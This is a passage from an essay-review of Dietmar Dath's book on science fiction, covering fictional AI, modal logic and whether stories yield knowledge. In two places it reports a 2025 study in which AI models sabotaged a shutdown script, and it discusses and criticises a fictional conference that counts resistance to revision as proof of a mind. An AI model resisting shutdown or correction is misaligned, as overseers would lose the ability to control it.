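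Hawk's confidence is based on a legal definition. In the novel, a conference on the Moon has abandoned the Turing test because people are too weak to resist deceiving themselves. Dath calls this a deep insight and writes that people think they can feel a fetish breathing as soon as somebody paints a human face on it.

The conference therefore recognises only a program that "could resist revision" and actively fight for itself, regardless of how well it talks. It holds that a personality was never real if someone can replace it by changing a few settings in the code. It bases this on the idea that "the only true human act was resistance."

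Dath translates the rule into terms that fit present-day chatbots. If someone changed a chatbot's "temperature" (how readily it departs from the most probable next word) or its weights (the strengths of the connections in its neural network), and it then behaved differently, its feelings would not have changed in the conference's view, because it never had any. Dath explains this view without fully siding with Hawk, whose attitude he calls rather smug.

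The rule is too strict as a test for minds. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and stop when a doctor lowers the dose. A small chemical change altered part of their personality, and many of them could not resist it, but nobody concludes that they had no real personality before. Someone who is drugged in secret can't refuse and still has a mind, so it doesn't save the rule to reply that patients can refuse their pills. Whether a program could refuse a change would depend on whether its owners let it alter its own files, so the same program could count as a true intelligence on one computer and a mere appliance on another.

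The rule is also too lenient. Speedy protects himself vigorously, but only because the manufacturer turned up that setting to protect an expensive robot. Some computer viruses reinstall themselves after being deleted, and nobody thinks they have minds. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, reported that several OpenAI models had sabotaged a script that would have shut them down partway through a series of maths problems. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded the models for getting around obstacles. If developers can produce resistance by changing a few settings, the resistance isn't real by the conference's own reasoning.

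McDonald's objection applies here as well. A machine clever enough to resist might accept a small revision to avoid a larger one, so its passivity would prove as little as a failed Turing test. The rule does capture that a being with a mind usually has something to lose, though a joke about Marvin cannot establish this.

Dath opens the third part of his essay by stating that computer programs are texts. People write, read, translate and sometimes interpret them, though he notes that machines now do some of the reading and writing. Researchers are already developing interventions like those in Morehouse's novel, but for diagnosis. Their field, which Dath introduces as "explainable artificial intelligence" (XAI), examines, among other things, the paths an input takes through the layers of a neural network. He thinks this work is necessary because otherwise people won't know whether the systems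 they have built understand anything, and will soon barely understand what the systems do.

Researchers have made some progress since then. In 2025 a team at Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku often selected a rhyme word before writing the line that ended with it. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of that word, the model ended the line differently. By the standards of Morehouse's conference, the altered line would count against the model. The researchers used it to learn how the model plans, which they could do without first deciding whether it has a mind. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

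### Bodies, rebellions and chatbots

Dath moves easily between discussing a robot waitress and a chatbot. In Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, the SF writers Judith and Christian Vogt argue that fictional AI and today's generative AI, which produces text or images from patterns in its training data, have much less in common than technology companies would like people to believe. They compare the two to circles that only partly overlap.

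Nearly all fictional AIs have a body. The Vogts point out that in *Frankenstein* the artificial body came first, and that a disembodied mind can usually take over a machine or build itself one. Fictional AIs also rebel, like Harlan Ellison's murderous computer AM, HAL in *2001* and Skynet in *The Terminator*. In the Vogts' reading, people know that they exploit one another and are ruining their planet, so they imagine a rational machine that condemns them for it.

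The Vogts find another difference in the work people want machines to do. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and goes back to a Slavic word for drudgery. SF writers imagined machines that would take over heavy or boring jobs. The Vogts say these writers never wished for machines that would paint pictures and write novels while people went on with the drudgery. This is a little too sweeping, because writing machines have a long history in satire and SF. Jonathan Swift put one in *Gulliver's Travels* in 1726, though he was mocking the idea rather than wishing for it.

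*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay mainly on short fiction of the previous decade, reaches a related conclusion. It finds SF "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect the rise of machine learning, although AI is a common theme in it. Morehouse's novel fits this finding fairly well, since people at its conference talk about getting into the code and changing a few specifications, and Dath has to supply the temperature and the weights himself.

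The Vogts agree with Dath about projection. They cite a short animated film made in 1944 by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. It showed only moving geometric shapes, but viewers saw chases, fights and love stories. The Vogts think that people who sense a consciousness behind ChatGPT's answers are making the same mistake. They disagree with the view at Morehouse's conference, where resistance counts as the mark of a real mind, because they think the expectation that a machine will rebel is itself a human projection.

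They still expect AI to be dangerous when its goals are badly stated, and use the well-known thought experiment in which an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible turns the whole planet into them. The shutdown experiments of 2025 fit this explanation. A model trained to finish its task may interfere with a shutdown without fearing death or wanting freedom, the motives SF writers usually supply.

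Their technical claims describe the systems of 2024, and some are out of date. They cite image generators' trouble with drawing five fingers as evidence that such programs understand nothing, but better generators no longer have this trouble. Another example was already wrong when they used it. They report that an American air force officer, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulated drone that attacked its own command post because this would earn it more points. Hamilton had withdrawn the story in June 2023, saying that he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment. Like the paper clips, the drone illustrates how a goal can go wrong, but it is not an observed failure of a real system.

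### Allies on Venus

In Dath's own early work *Phonon* (2001), as Vedder summarises it, robots that pass for human beings infiltrate an alternative Germany and even the staff of a music magazine. The machines in *Die Abschaffung der Arten* (2008) are harder to classify as friends or enemies. One of them, Katahomenleandraleal, is made of ceramics and electronic scrap and can think and feel. It lives with a human composer, and together they create an army that sets out to conquer the world. Many generations later, on Venus, the robot Zagreus mentors a young man.

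A passage from the same novel, quoted in *portrait dietmar dath*, describes a person as a "sum of meanings" that can act and can move from a brain to a computer, another brain or even a liquid without losing its identity. The conference in Morehouse's novel asks what happens when someone changes the program and keeps the machine, whereas Dath's characters keep something like the program when they move to a new machine. If a person is a sum of meanings, what someone rewrites matters far more than what the person is made of. Dath's later remark that programs are texts fits this view.

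Dath published the essay *Maschinenwinter* ("Machine Winter") in the same year as that novel. In the essay, he argues that everyone could live in prosperity if people abolished capitalism and used computers to plan the world economy. He treats computers here as tools that could do calculations a planned economy needs, and he thinks capitalism keeps people from using them for the common good.

In *Venus siegt* ("Venus Victorious", 2015), he gives the machines a much larger part. The novel takes place several hundred years from now, after the inhabitants of Venus have thrown off Earth's rule. According to the publisher's description, which the weekly *Jungle World* reprinted in 2017, they are running a vast social experiment to find out whether people, robots and artificial intelligences in the network can live together as equals. Their new government promises to end exploitation and dependence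 for good.

Treating computers as equals complicates the socialism of *Maschinenwinter*. A computer that is an equal, rather than a tool for carrying out the plan, must have some say in that plan and may refuse its part. In *Venus siegt*, Dath has human and artificial intelligence depend on each other and work as allies instead of going to war. Their alliance opens the way to forms of life that neither could have developed alone, so he does not present it as a finished utopia.

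## Can stories about what never happens help people think about technological futures?

Nobody will ever live on the Venus of Dath's *Venus siegt*, where people and machines try to live as equals. Dath nonetheless thinks that stories like this teach readers something about the world they do live in. He scatters his reasons over hundreds of pages. Pieced together from the passages his reviewers quote, the argument runs like this:

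1. An SF story sets aside what readers expect from daily life and from science.
2. Its writer chooses other laws and follows them to their consequences.
3. Readers thereby meet situations that nobody has experienced.
4. Seen from there, the actual world looks like one possibility among others.

This is what Dath means when he writes that the genre "thinks" and that fiction is a special sort of science. On page 872, which Spiegel quotes, he calls SF a machine that "helps people forget knowledge" so that they can imagine and depict new knowledge. Existing knowledge can get in the way of new ideas. The psychologist Karl Duncker once asked people to mount a candle on a door, and gave them drawing pins, small boxes and other objects. The solution is to pin a box to the door as a shelf. People found it more often when the boxes were empty, because they saw a full box only as a container. They could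 solve the problem while still knowing what a box is, as long as they stopped treating its usual use as its only one.

Dath makes his boldest claim at the end of his argument, on page 404, where he writes that SF shows people how they can see the world differently, mostly to convey that it *could be* different. In the same passage, which Fricke quotes, he describes this as carrying sentences from epistemology, the theory of what people can know, to ontology, the theory of what there is. But being able to see the world differently does not mean that it could be different. People can imagine a perpetual motion machine in detail, for example, even though it is impossible to build one.

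### Exploring instead of predicting

On Dath's account, an SF writer commits only to what would follow from the laws the writer has chosen, while a forecaster commits to what will happen. So neither the flying cars that never arrived nor the predictions that happened to come true count for or against his argument. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone underground and talk to each other through screens. A reader in 1909 could learn something from it about depending on machines, whether or not anyone later invented the video call.

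Judith and Christian Vogt, in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, also deny that prediction is SF's job, and accuse the technology industry of misunderstanding this. In their view, SF writers move the hopes and fears of the present to a place with more room to speculate. *Science-Fiction-Futurologien* (Grillmayr 2026), a study of the uneasy relations between SF and futures research, quotes Ursula K. Le Guin making a similar point. She insisted that in *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a novel set on a planet whose people have no fixed sex, she was describing people as they already are, not predicting what they would become.

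Dath claims more for science fiction than the Vogts or Le Guin do. If it only disguises present worries, readers will mostly find in it what already worried them. He thinks they can also discover other possibilities.

Professional futurists have largely given up prediction too. Grillmayr explains that they write several short scenarios and compare them, so that planners will be less surprised by unlikely developments. Brian David Johnson, then the in-house futurist at the chip maker Intel, turned this into a recipe for stories, which he calls "science fiction prototyping". The writer picks a technology, invents a place and some people, works out how the technology affects their lives and what might go wrong, and then asks what they have learned. Grillmayr watched engineering students in Arizona do this in ninety minutes. Their teacher had encouraged hopeful futures, but a surprising number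 wrote about World War III.

Johnson's recipe resembles Dath's argument, except that Johnson starts from existing science and hopes for more successful products. The workshops show that people want to use stories as thinking tools, but not that the tools work. A little evidence on whether they do comes from Matthew Schneider-Mayerson's survey, published in 2018, of 161 American readers of novels about climate change. Many said that the books had made them imagine environmental futures, but these readers were already more concerned about the climate than other people, and some reported little besides distress. Readers' own accounts also can't establish whether the books improved their thinking.

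### Possible worlds and the Barcan formula

Lenhart says that Dath is mainly interested in how possibility relates to reality. Modal logic is the branch of logic that deals with this. Logicians write □*p* for "*p* must be so" and ◇*p* for "*p* could be so", and the two are connected:

¬□*p* ↔ ◇¬*p*

In words, *p* is not necessary exactly when *p* could be false. This explains why Dath recommends SF as an antidote to dogma. A dogmatist says that things must be as they are, and a single possible exception refutes that. But the exception has to be possible, not just something a reader can picture.

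According to Fricke, Dath calls SF's way of working "modal-realist" (page 131). Modal realism is the American philosopher David Lewis's view that all possible worlds exist just as ours does. The word "actual" then works like "here" and refers to the speaker's own world. Nobody can visit or observe another world, since the worlds share neither space nor time. On this view, an SF story whose events are possible is true of some existing world, but modal realism doesn't determine which stories meet that condition.

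Fictional characters raise another problem for modal realism. Asimov never says how many screws hold the robot Speedy together, so countless robots in countless worlds fit the story equally well, and nothing makes one of them Speedy rather than another. Vacek (2018), in *Fiction*, argues that modal realism cannot account for talk about fiction, and proposes two responses to the problem of characters. Fricke explains Dath's label through negative induction and does not mention Lewis, so Dath may only mean that SF writers treat possibilities as if they were real. That would suit a materialist better, and so would the philosopher Nelson Goodman's view, the opposite of Lewis's, which Grillmayr quotes: "All possible worlds lie within the actual one."

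Spiegel doesn't say what Dath does with his Barcan formulas. The American logician Ruth Barcan published the original in 1946:

◇∃*x* *F*(*x*) → ∃*x* ◇*F*(*x*)

According to the Barcan formula, if there could be an *F*, then there is something that could be an *F*. Let *F* mean "is a thinking machine of a kind that nobody ever builds", and suppose that such a machine is possible. Then something already exists that could be such a machine. The obvious candidate is a heap of silicon and copper, but if the finished machine is a new thing, as a child is, then the heap could only become its material.

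A model with two worlds shows the difficulty. Our world contains only the heap, *a*, while the other contains *a* and a thinking machine, *b*. In our world it is true that there could be a thinking machine, because *b* exists in the other world, but nothing here could be one, because *a* isn't a thinking machine in either world. The formula therefore fails if other worlds may contain things that ours lacks.

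The formula's best-known living defender, the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, replies that *b* does exist in our world, but not as a concrete object. Every machine that engineers could have built but didn't would then be a thing that has no weight or location but could have had both. This should make a Marxist uncomfortable if he offers SF as a cure for Platonism, the belief in a realm of unchanging ideas behind the things people can touch. The formula wouldn't rescue his argument anyway, because it starts from "if there could be an *F*", and a story would have to show that there could be one.

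### Science as a productive force

Marxists use the term "productive forces" for the labour, tools, machines and knowledge with which people produce things. Marx expected these forces to outgrow the social order in which they developed. Science is an unusual case because scientists also keep changing how science works. In the passage on modal realism that Fricke quotes, Dath connects SF with this "self-change" of science, at a time when mathematics has cast doubt on the principle of induction.

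The sentence is nearly unreadable, but an episode from physics fits it well. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity, but it had extra solutions that nobody wanted. In 1931 he concluded that they described an unknown particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, and a year later Carl Anderson found it. Dirac had followed a mathematical law to a consequence that nobody had seen, rather than generalising from observed cases. Dath expects something very similar of an SF writer.

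On this reading, "fiction is a special sort of science" is a serious proposal. SF writers practise, as play, a method that physicists use in earnest. But novels can't be tested the way Dirac's equation was. It had to agree with what physicists already knew about electrons, and Anderson's photographs could have proved it wrong.

The political part of the argument doesn't depend on physics. If new machines change what a society can do, then people who take the present order for a law of nature are mistaken, and a story might show them this. But Dath's procedure works for any politics. Grillmayr points out that there is dogmatic, reactionary and even fascist SF. In Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), which has an invented alloy and an invented motor, the ablest industrialists go on strike and civilisation collapses. Rand follows the laws she sets for her world, but one of them is that almost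 all competence belongs to a few people, so her premises already contain her conclusion. A story about a socialist Venus carries the same risk. Such stories can correct the mistake only for readers who notice that the author chose the laws.

### What a story can establish

Grillmayr quotes the literary scholar Peter Swirski's phrase for the general puzzle, "milking real knowledge from unreal cows". Scientists and philosophers do this in thought experiments. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy stones fell faster than light ones and somebody tied a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more, so it should fall faster. The assumption leads to a contradiction, which Galileo could show without a physical experiment.

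His argument succeeds because he took the assumption from his opponents, whereas Dath's writer makes one up. Such a story can show at most that if these laws held, events like these might follow. Even that depends on the writer having made no mistakes, which is hard to check because novelists don't publish their derivations.

Some stories take most of their laws from the real world, which brings them closer to Galileo's thought experiments. Thomas Macho and Annette Wunschel, whom Grillmayr cites, say that a thought experiment usually changes the world in one place and checks the effects in many others. Ken Wharton's story "Down and Out" puts intelligent creatures into the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. However likely or unlikely such creatures are, readers learn about Europa because the story draws on real research about the moon.

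A story with wholly invented laws can also teach readers about their own expectations. In *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Le Guin writes: "The king was pregnant." Readers who are surprised by this discover that they had assumed a king must be a man, and they would discover it even if a planet like the novel's were impossible. That is less than Dath promises, but it is useful to anyone thinking about technology. The historian Peter Bowler, also quoted by Grillmayr, observes that once a technology has won, people assume its superiority was always obvious, although those involved at the time could not tell which would win. A story in which a rival technology wins is a good way to counter that assumption.

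Dath also says that some things would have to stay unthought without SF, which overstates the case. Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies needed only two stones and some string. Laurent Binet's novel *Civilizations* (2019), in which the Incas conquer Europe, uses no future technology, yet readers see how differently history might have gone. The Vogts suspect that people insist on separating SF from fantasy mainly because they fear for SF's reputation.

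SF has an advantage when an experiment would be too dangerous to run. The German philosopher Hans Jonas valued its vivid thought experiments because they could warn people of nuclear war or environmental ruin. But he wanted them to be *well-informed*, which is stricter than letting writers choose the laws of their fictional worlds almost at will.

### Suvin and Lem

Spiegel finds Dath's position very close to Suvin's "cognitive estrangement", in which "cognitive" covers both the scientific look of the invented world and the insight that readers gain from it. Suvin took estrangement from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who wanted audiences to see that people had made social conditions and could change them, a conclusion Dath reaches through logic.

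Suvin ties SF to the scientific norms of its time, but he leaves room for freely chosen laws like Dath's because he also allows worlds built by analogy, which may be quite fantastic as long as they are consistent. He then adds a test that is missing from the quoted parts of Dath's theory. For Suvin, a novum is worth only as much as the insight it gives into relations that are imaginary but coherent and historical, so consistency alone is not enough.

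Lem, who demanded the same rigour as Dath, offers another way to see this problem. The Polish original of his study, *Fantastyka i futurologia*, appeared in 1970 (Spiegel gives 1964, which is the date of Lem's *Summa technologiae*). In a 1973 essay, Lem compared some stories to chess, an "empty game" whose pieces have meaning only in relation to one another. A chess player may be perfectly rigorous and learn nothing about kings or bishops. Spiegel summarises Dath as saying that SF gives the imagination a training ground with rules. That description fits chess rather well too, so SF could provide valuable training without helping readers find anything out.

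### A book that calls itself science fiction

Late in *Niegeschichte* (p. 735), Dath announces that the book is itself SF. He says he has been writing from a tau-zero standpoint, because he surveys all of SF as if it were complete. The subject of this "SF novel" is never-history itself. Its technology is functorial literary analysis, which is fictional but real within the book.

Spiegel thinks this may be a charming, playful hint that the functors and Barcan formulas are not entirely serious, or it may be an admission that Dath only wanted to seem to be saying something clever and that his 900 pages of learning are for show. Fricke is delighted by the move, while Lenhart leaves open how seriously anyone can take it and remarks that it might confirm the prejudice that hard SF is half-baked fantasy about technology.

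An admission of fraud seems unlikely. Vedder says Dath considers himself a rationalist and a man of the Enlightenment. Fricke writes that for Dath thinking, playing and learning belong together (page 759), so he can be playful and serious at the same time.

If we take Dath at his word and treat functorial analysis as part of the story, it no longer matters much that he never specifies the objects and arrows of his categories. A fictional technology doesn't have to work, any more than the engine in *Tau Zero* does. But a fictional method can't be evidence that fiction produces knowledge, so the case for SF as a thinking machine has to rest on the four steps alone, and those can be put in ordinary words. Lenhart has little patience with the functors but agrees with Dath that SF really is a thinking machine.
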